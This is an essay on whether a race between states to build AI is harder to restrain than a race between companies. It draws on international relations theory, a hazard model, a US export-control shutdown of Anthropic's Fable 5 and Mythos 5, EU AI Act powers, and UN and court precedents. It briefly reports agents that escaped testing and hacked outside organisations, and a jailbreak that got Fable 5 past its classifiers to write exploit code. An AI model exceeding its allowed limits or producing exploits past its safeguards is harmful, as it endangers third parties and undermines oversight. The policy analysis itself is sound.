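# Who can restrain states in an AI race? Government power over AI companies and the lack of any authority over governments

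## The argument that a race between states is harder to stop

A government can order a company on its territory to switch off an AI model. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the United States used export controls to do this to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. No ministry, court or international body can give such an order to the United States or China.

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable AI systems before a rival does. Companies compete in it, and governments have a growing stake in the result. Some competitors openly say that the pace is too high. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". A competitor that slows down alone may lose its place, so people who propose a slower race tend to end up looking for an authority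 that can slow everyone at once. A government can do this to the companies in its country, but states have no authority above them, so some conclude that a race between states would be harder to stop than a race between companies.

### Authority, restraint, sovereignty and anarchy

An *outside authority* is a body that is not competing, can order every competitor within its reach to stop, and can enforce that order without their consent. A government that builds its own frontier models does not meet the first condition, even if it licenses everyone else's. A regulator whose powers end at a border is an outside authority only for the developers inside it. A pledge that companies are free to drop cannot be enforced without their consent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies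 signed in September 2026, sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop.

*Restraint* is a broader term than *authority* and covers anything that slows or stops a developer, including an order, a bargain, a threat or a loss of political support at home. The accord may prove to be a restraint, but it is not an outside authority. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. An authority is necessary only if developers are to be required to do so.

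*Sovereignty* is a state's standing as the final authority on its own territory, with no superior abroad. This is why a state may command an AI company on its territory, but nobody may command the state. In the study of international relations, *anarchy* means the absence of a government above states. It does not mean disorder, since states still trade, conduct diplomacy and have long periods of peace under it.

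A *frontier developer* is an organisation, private or public, that builds the most capable AI models of its time. A *state programme* is frontier development that a government owns or directs rather than only regulates. The two can be hard to tell apart. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, dependence on public contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes, and that by this measure it has already begun. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5 per cent stake. That stake alone would not make OpenAI a state programme, because the government would neither own nor direct the company.

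### Hobbes and Waltz

People have long observed that rulers have no ruler. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes considers how people would live with no common power over them. He names competition, diffidence (meaning distrust) and glory as the three causes of quarrel. Distrust drives even peaceable people to seek power, because someone who would be content with modest holdings cannot be sure that his neighbours are content with theirs, and his safest course is to gain power over them first. Under such conditions nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. Promises do not help because, as he writes in chapter 17, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". People escape only by handing their power to one person or assembly that can make them keep their agreements.

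Kings have not made such a transfer among themselves. Hobbes describes them as "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. Yet he finds this more bearable than anarchy among individuals, because rulers who arm themselves protect their subjects' work, such as farming, and so spare them the misery of individuals who live without a ruler.

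Hobbes's reason for tolerating anarchy among states assumes that a state's weapons do not endanger its own subjects. Cannons on a border met that assumption well enough, but an AI system that its makers might lose control of does not, because trying to get ahead by building it puts the subjects of both rulers at risk. His reason is therefore weaker for this kind of race than for the rivalries he knew.

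Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, built a theory on the same contrast in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He called politics inside a state hierarchic, because some have the right to command and others have the duty to obey. He called politics among states anarchic, because states are formally equal and none has to obey another. A citizen under attack can call on a government, but nobody has a duty to protect a state, so states rely on their own means of protection, which Waltz called *self-help*. The distinction concerns how politics is organised rather than how peaceful it is, and Waltz pointed out that civil wars have been among the bloodiest wars.

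In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this argument to AI almost unchanged. They write that in a system "with no central authority", states rely on their own strength more from a need for security than from a desire to dominate, and that AI may become a foundation of that strength. Critics of Waltz don't dispute that states have no government above them, but reply that this settles little by itself, since states can learn to treat one another as partners as well as enemies.

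### The argument step by step

1. Rivalry shortens the time that developers spend finding and fixing faults.
2. Firms in one country compete under an outside authority.
3. Rival great powers compete under none.
4. When the competitors become states, development moves out from under an outside authority into a field that has none.
5. No other restraint on states is as strong as that authority is on firms.

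Conclusion: the move makes the race harder to slow.

The conclusion is only that a race between states is harder to stop than one between firms, so the first might still slow down and the second might continue unchecked. It depends mostly on premise 5, because the first four steps establish only that states lack one kind of restraint. Treaties, domestic opposition, or the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction might restrain a government as firmly as a licence restrains a firm. If any of them does, the conclusion fails even though no authority stands above states.

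The words "in one country" in premise 2 matter because an American and a Chinese company have no common authority over them today. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, argues in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026) that regulation by one country alone is ineffective, since many startups already use Chinese models, which are cheaper and increasingly competitive. Part of the danger that the argument attributes to a race between states therefore already exists in the race between companies. The shift to state programmes has a narrower effect, which is to remove a check within each country. Washington and Beijing can now each stop their own developers without being competitors themselves. A government that runs the programme itself gives up that position, and no authority above states takes its place.

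Premise 4 describes what happens if states become the developers, but does not say whether they will. People in the AI industry are discussing the possibility. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in early 2026 that it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person) were a government project. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current course.

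How much harm the lack of an authority does depends on what the competitors want. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a two-player race with four possible outcomes. In one, both sides pause voluntarily, and an authority would have nothing to do. In another, both race, and in a third, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The lack of an authority does the most harm in the fourth, where both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. An enforceable order would then give both sides what they already prefer.

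### Why rivalry matters even if progress is gradual

Because AI improves gradually, faults show up in weaker systems before stronger ones exist. This early warning is one reply to the whole argument, but it helps only if developers take the time to correct the faults, and taking that time puts them at a disadvantage in a race.

Gan, an economist, puts this into a formula. His model follows capability, F, from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The total hazard on the way is

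H = ∫ [ h(F) / f(F) + k(F) ] · e^(−σ·t(F)) dF, from F = 0 to F = 1

Here h is the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in use, k is the danger of training a stronger one, f is the speed at which capability rises, t(F) is the month in which it reaches F, and σ is the safety knowledge that developers gain per month. Slowing down lowers f, which raises h/f because developers spend more months exposed at each level. It also makes t(F) later, which shrinks the exponential term because knowledge has more time to accumulate. At Gan's baseline σ of 0.086, an extra month of learning cuts the remaining hazard by about 8 per cent, and an extra year cuts it by nearly two thirds. If σ is zero, slowing down only adds exposure, so a slow developer runs a greater risk than a fast one.

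Amodei attaches the same condition to his own proposal. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects an extra year or two to greatly reduce risk if developers use the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

Gan then models three labs competing for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, but each lab considers only its own share of the danger it adds by moving faster, while it gets the full benefit of arriving earlier and being more likely to win. The racing labs reach the goal in 18 months. With a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of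 the way, and most of the gain is lost.

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan tuned the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that speed. The model's own result is the size of the gap between racing and a common rule, given those inputs. The model is also about labs, so it applies to governments only to the extent that they face similar incentives.

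Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers preregistered the prediction that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

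In exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and this held across the regressions. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker because the coefficient on race position is significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). These findings come from 338 people in an artificial game where each player risked only their own setback, so they are weak evidence about company boards or cabinets. But they fit the mechanism that premise 1 needs, in which a rival's last move can matter more than the size of the danger.

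*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a contest between the United States and China would draw time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy, and make cooperation on safety harder.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can encourage it. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, adds that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for fear of a backlash from the public and regulators. These are fair objections to any claim that racing always leads to recklessness. But liability and regulatory backlash work on firms because courts and regulators have power over them, so these two pressures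 are poor grounds for expecting rival states to be careful. From here on, premise 1 is granted and the dispute is about the other four.

### Whether an authority exists, is willing, and is competent

Debates about who could stop an AI race often conflate three questions: whether an authority exists, whether it is willing to act, and whether it acts competently. The June 2026 shutdown showed that the United States government has power over American developers, but in September it was unwilling to act. Within three days of Amodei's call for a slower pace, President Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express.

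Leicht harshly criticizes the administration's competence in the June decision. He says it wanted to protect domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, without seriously considering how the shutdown would affect allies. He describes officials who assemble evidence ad hoc and act on personal loyalties. Even if he is right, one can still hold that the government has authority over AI companies, since the model went offline when the administration ordered it.

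The three failings call for different remedies. An unwilling government may change its mind after an election or an accident, and a clumsy one can write better rules and hire people who understand the technology. A missing authority has to be created, and only the states that would have to submit to it can create it. Evidence that the US government regulates AI badly, or would rather not regulate it, therefore does not refute premise 2. A sincere wish by both the US and Chinese governments to slow down would not refute premise 3 either, because with no authority above them they would still have to trust each other or find a way to check that the other was slowing down.

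Whether an authority is willing to act matters to the comparison in premise 5, because one that never acts restrains nobody. If governments leave their AI companies alone, little restraint is lost when development moves from companies to governments. A fair comparison looks at how much, in practice, governments restrain companies and how much treaties, threats and domestic politics restrain governments.

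## What a government can do to an AI company

A government restrains a company by controlling things the company needs. Courts can fine it, freeze its bank accounts and jail managers who defy an order. Police can enter its offices and its data centres, which take years to build and cannot be moved abroad. Many of its staff are subject to the same courts, and most customers will stop paying for a service that becomes illegal. A government therefore seldom needs to use force against a large company, because the company's lawyers can predict that it would lose.

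The same order can also bind every competitor in the country, so that no company falls behind the others by obeying. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone does fall behind. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can stop one AI company, but the episode provides much less evidence about whether it could slow all of them together.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend software against attack. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

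Within three days the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about. It later reported that, in its own tests, eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could all do the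 exploit task. Anthropic also says that the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

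Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

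Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 remained under the original order. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

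To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. The government thus also gained a say over models that Anthropic had not yet built.

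### A legal basis that no court tested

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's order was new in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world.

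The department published neither the letter nor the evidence behind it, so commentators had to guess at the legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain how those services would use the models.

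Both grounds concern exports, so the order was lawful only if letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department could reply that a rival might train its own model on many such answers, a practice known as distillation. But the ban on releases to foreigners inside the United States already exempts ordinary software in machine-readable form, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

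Mayer Brown adds that the department's own opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. But he says the department would still have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep such answers from foreign users, which the two sides disputed.

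No judge ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. By then the order had kept the models offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same evening, since a company that waits for a judge before complying risks criminal penalties. A government can therefore keep an AI company's models offline for weeks even on doubtful legal grounds, though a court might narrow that power in a later case.

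### What the June order left alone

The order controlled who could use two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, although the company's foreign researchers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 while it was in force. A company can keep improving a model it has taken off the market and use it in its own research, so a government that wanted to slow the race directly would have to restrict training as well as sales. It could do so by the same means, since the data centres are on its territory. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), speculated that people worried about AI might welcome the directive because it could slow development. It may have done so indirectly, by unsettling investors just after Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public.

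The order also applied to only one company. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, so OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 while Anthropic's best product was offline. This is the opposite of the common rule in Gan's model. Anthropic lost ground by obeying. Some observers suspected that this was the purpose, because the company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk.

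Other developers felt some pressure. Mayer Brown writes that on 26 June another company, at the government's request, released its new models to only a small group of partners after giving officials a preview. OpenAI complained, according to Axios, that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, was questioned about the episode and asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary procedure for sharing models before release (S&P Global, 2026). So the June order may have influenced companies that never received a letter, but none of them had to train its next model more slowly.

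### Fines, recalls, audits and compulsory supply

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission explicit powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a danger if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and well-supported concern about EU-wide harm.

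Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with its requests. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The law also lets the Commission make a provider's voluntary promises binding.

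So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a frontier developer or forced one to withdraw a model.

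A European Commission inquiry may show how far these powers extend. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient. Lawyers doubt that the law covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents broke out while the companies were testing them. If the lawyers are right, European officials can take a finished model off the market but have much less power over development and testing, the stage at which a race between developers largely takes place.

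The European Commission is likely to move more slowly than Washington did in June, working through questions, evaluations and talks. But its rules cover every provider on the market, and a company can read them before it releases a model. Lutnick stopped one company in an evening under unwritten rules. To slow several developers at once, a government would need both the speed of the American order and the breadth of the European law, and neither government has yet combined them.

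American states have also legislated. SB 315 in Illinois requires audits of frontier developers. An audit gives officials evidence that does not come only from the developer or a competitor, though it does not stop anyone by itself. Officials had little evidence of this kind in June.

Governments can also compel a company to do more. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets presidents require companies to put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders. In 2023, a Biden administration order used the act's information-gathering provisions to make developers report on their largest training runs and their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compelling a developer to supply a model would be a much bigger step. Kahn reports that when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's preferred contract terms in early 2026, Trump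 told federal agencies to stop using its models, which put pressure on the company without forcing it to supply anything. Authority over developers could be used to slow a race, but a president who wanted to win could use it to speed companies up.

### Why governments hold back

The American government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, set up a voluntary procedure for developers to show a model to the government up to 30 days before release. The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary. By then Trump had dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax. At the July hearing Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials with these views may still intervene suddenly when a particular model alarms them, as they did in June, but they are unlikely to limit how fast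 the whole industry develops AI.

Governments may also lack the knowledge to use their powers well. The June executive order gave departments 60 days to develop a classified test for dangerous cyber abilities in AI models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that Lutnick almost certainly acted before that test was ready. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and was not "based on a phone call", but he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, had not formally reviewed the letter. Amazon's researchers may have been right, but a government that first hears of a danger from a company with money at stake needs its own experts to check the claim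 quickly.

Governments also need the companies they regulate. The first outside users to regain Mythos 5 were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, because the model the government feared attackers would use was also valuable to defenders. Allies also lost access, and Axios reports that their cyber defences suffered. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, which gave the administration its own reason to settle quickly. The settlement made the government more dependent on Anthropic, which promised to lend technical staff to government evaluators and provide computing power for their tests. This should improve the tests, but officials will partly rely on the company's help to judge its own products.

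The last limit is territorial. One of the eight models that reproduced the Fable exploit in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, which a Chinese company makes and which Lutnick's letter did not affect. Anthropic maintained that the exploit was minor, in which case the shutdown achieved little. Even if it was as dangerous as the administration believed, the same danger remained available from a developer that no American official could order to stop. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry whom Kahn also quotes, thought the ban on foreign staff would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China, where they would work outside American jurisdiction.

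A government can gain power over foreign companies by controlling access to its market. The European Commission says its rules bind every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. American companies earn money in Europe, so a recall or a fine would hurt them. But the EU has less power over these companies than Washington does, because a developer that finds the rules too strict can keep a model out of Europe and still train it in the United States. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission struggled to get access to Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said that once enforcement began in August, the EU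 would ensure that it got access if needed.

### Why some developers want to be regulated

Anthropic had asked for a version of this power shortly before the government used it. In an early June essay on AI policy, quoted by Rozenshtein, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found that it presented unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In Anthropic's view, the government used the power without that protection in the letter that arrived days later. After the dispute, the company still called for strong regulation and asked that it apply equally to all frontier developers.

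By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was asking for the whole industry to slow down, not only for a way to block unsafe products. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), staff at AI companies also asked for government action on the pace of development. They turn to governments because a cautious company that slows down alone only lets a less cautious competitor get ahead.

Sacks disputes this explanation and has accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to a company's own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that holds every developer to the same pace protects whoever is ahead when it starts. But the objection is about how the rule would distribute the gains, and a government could address that when drafting it. The objection does not show that the government lacks the power to impose such a rule.

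Premise 2 is therefore correct about the power governments have over AI companies. A government can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, and the company will comply before any court has decided whether the order was legal. The premise is much weaker as a description of how developers compete today, because by late 2026 neither the US government nor the EU had ordered frontier developers as a group to slow down. Companies now mostly face the possibility that governments will use this power, and governments would escape that constraint if they took over development themselves.

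## Whether anything stands above states

To halt a company, a government has to learn of a fault, issue an order and make the company obey. To keep rivals from gaining, it also has to bind the other developers. The US government took the first three steps against Fable 5. Suppose the model had instead belonged to a US or Chinese state programme, and other countries had good reason to think it dangerous. Premise 3 holds if no international body could take the same steps against either government.

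Even finding a fault in a government's model would be difficult. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 because Anthropic was selling access to it. A government can keep a model inside its own laboratories, so that foreigners learn about it only through spies, leaks or official announcements. International inspectors do visit nuclear plants, but under treaties that the host state has accepted. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to review existing research, but the panel has no right to enter data centres.

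Binding every rival equally would be no easier. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a UN advisory body's comparison of some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. Only the seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all of them, and more than a hundred states had joined none. China, one of the two leading AI powers, is not in the G7, so at least some of these efforts did not include it.

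### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council comes closest to an authority over states. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it decides what counts as a threat to international peace and can respond with measures from trade embargoes to military force. UN members have agreed, under Article 25, to carry out its decisions. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In 2014 the Council applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could presumably apply it to a reckless AI programme.

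Against a weaker state, the UN Security Council can take every step that a government takes against a company. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, sent inspectors to find them, and kept a trade embargo in place to make Iraq cooperate. It has had less success with North Korea, which still has nuclear weapons even though the Council has ordered it since 2006 to abandon them.

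The United States and China could each veto such an order if the Security Council tried to address one to them. A Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A member involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on Chapter VII measures. The other members cannot abolish the veto, because an amendment to the Charter takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend that a state stop.

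If the United States and China agreed on a common limit on AI training, they could, with the support of the other permanent members, have the UN Security Council forbid any third country to exceed it. The Council would then have real authority over that country. The United States and China would still be keeping to the limit by choice, since either could veto any attempt to enforce it against itself.

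### Courts that depend on consent

The International Court of Justice in The Hague can rule on a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. A state can accept it for a single case, through a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration that covers future disputes with other states that have made one. It can attach exceptions to the declaration and later withdraw it. The United States had a declaration in force when Nicaragua sued it, and China has none in force.

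The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986) began on 9 April 1984, when Nicaragua accused the United States of arming the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Three days earlier, the Reagan administration had tried to exclude Central American disputes from the US declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. The judges decided they could hear the case anyway. The United States then stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it withdrew the declaration.

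The International Court of Justice continued without the United States and decided on 27 June 1986, by twelve votes to three, that the country had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua's affairs by training, arming and financing the contras. It also ruled against the United States over direct attacks on Nicaraguan territory, including two on Puerto Sandino in the autumn of 1983. Even so, the court held by eleven votes to four that it had to respect the terms of the original American declaration of consent, which excluded certain disputes under multilateral treaties. It therefore relied mainly on customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

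A state that wins such a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and Nicaragua did so within weeks. Five states proposed a draft resolution that July, and the United States vetoed it. A second draft, in October, called for "full and immediate compliance", and its sponsors objected that the United States was still financing military activities against Nicaragua. The United States vetoed that draft as well, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*. Nicaragua never received compensation, and a new government dropped the claim in 1991. American military aid to the contras had ended by then because Congress stopped it in 1988.

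China's best-known defeat came before an arbitral tribunal, a panel that decides a single dispute. States usually set one up by agreement, but a treaty can commit its members to arbitration in advance. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does this for many disputes, and China ratified it in 1996. When the Philippines began a case over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part. It argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which the tribunal had no authority to decide.

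Under the convention, a tribunal can hear a case even if one party does not take part. On 12 July 2016 its five members ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources inside its "nine-dash line", which covers most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island in Philippine waters. China declared the ruling null and void, and it still holds the islands it built. The convention provides no police or sanctions to enforce a ruling. The United States has never ratified the convention, so no state could have brought the same case against it.

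A case about AI would probably not get even this far. Nicaragua relied on a declaration the United States had made decades earlier, and the Philippines relied on a treaty China had ratified. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let a court or tribunal decide whether its AI development is safe enough to continue, and after these cases both have reason to be careful about what they sign.

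### Hierarchy between states

States also give each other orders without going through any court or council. The political scientist David Lake (2007) studies this kind of authority in *Escape from the State of Nature*. He accepts that the world as a whole has no government, but calls it a "fallacy of division" to conclude that every relationship between two states is therefore anarchic.

In *Regional hierarchy* (2009), Lake describes authority between states as an exchange. A dominant state provides protection and order, and in return a subordinate state complies with certain commands and regards them as legitimate. The hierarchy is deeper when the dominant state may regulate more of the subordinate's actions. It ranges from no authority to empire, and in between the dominant state might only forbid its subordinate to ally with a rival.

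Lake measured American hierarchy over other countries from 1950 to 2000. For security, he counted American troops relative to the local population and checked whether a country had allies that the United States did not share. For economics, he looked at how closely a country tied its currency to the dollar and how much it depended on American trade. By these measures, the most subordinate country in 1995 was Panama in security and Canada in economics. He reports that subordinate states spend less on defence, trade more, and are more likely to follow the dominant state into its wars.

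These figures measure dependence better than obedience. Canada's heavy trade with the United States does not prove that Canadian ministers follow Washington's orders. Still, a government that relies on American troops for its defence would struggle to continue an AI programme that Washington was determined to stop. Lake is right in this respect, and premise 3 is too broad if it covers all states.

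Lake does not find a hierarchy between the United States and China, the relationship that matters most to the argument about an AI race. China hosts no American troops and is not an American ally, so it would score zero on both security measures. By Lake's account, the United States has relatively little authority in East Asia and acts there as one of several great powers in a balance of power. No other state protects the United States and commands it in return. A dominant state in an AI race would also be a competitor, so it would not be an outside authority as defined earlier. Lake's hierarchies could still reduce the number of independent competitors. If Washington accepted a limit on its own programme, it could probably hold many of its allies to the same limit.

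### Enforcement by exclusion

Most states obey most international law most of the time, although no police force makes them. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) attributes part of this compliance to the practice in its title, which means denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland had law without a police force and left private people to act against outlaws, and the medieval church could excommunicate. Hathaway and Shapiro say that critics of international law assume a legal system must enforce its own rules, and do so by physical force, because modern states work that way.

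The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has one of the most elaborate systems of penalties. A country that breaks the rules can lose its right to trade in the controlled substances with other members. Once the treaty organisation decides to impose this penalty, every member must cut off the trade, including those that suffered no particular harm. Members do not retaliate by producing more ozone-depleting chemicals, since that would hurt everyone. Likewise, if one state trained a dangerous model in breach of an AI agreement, the others would gain nothing by training dangerous models in reply, so the penalty would have to fall on trade or some other benefit.

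Outcasting is therefore a serious objection to premise 3, and it could restrain a large state that wanted to keep its trading partners. But Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge its limits, several of which apply to the United States and China. The more a country contributes to a common arrangement, the more the other members lose by excluding it. Antigua won a World Trade Organization case against the United States over internet gambling, and the arbitrator allowed it to suspend American intellectual-property rights worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. It bought 58.2 per cent of its imports from the United States and relied on American protection, so it had far more to lose than to gain from a quarrel.

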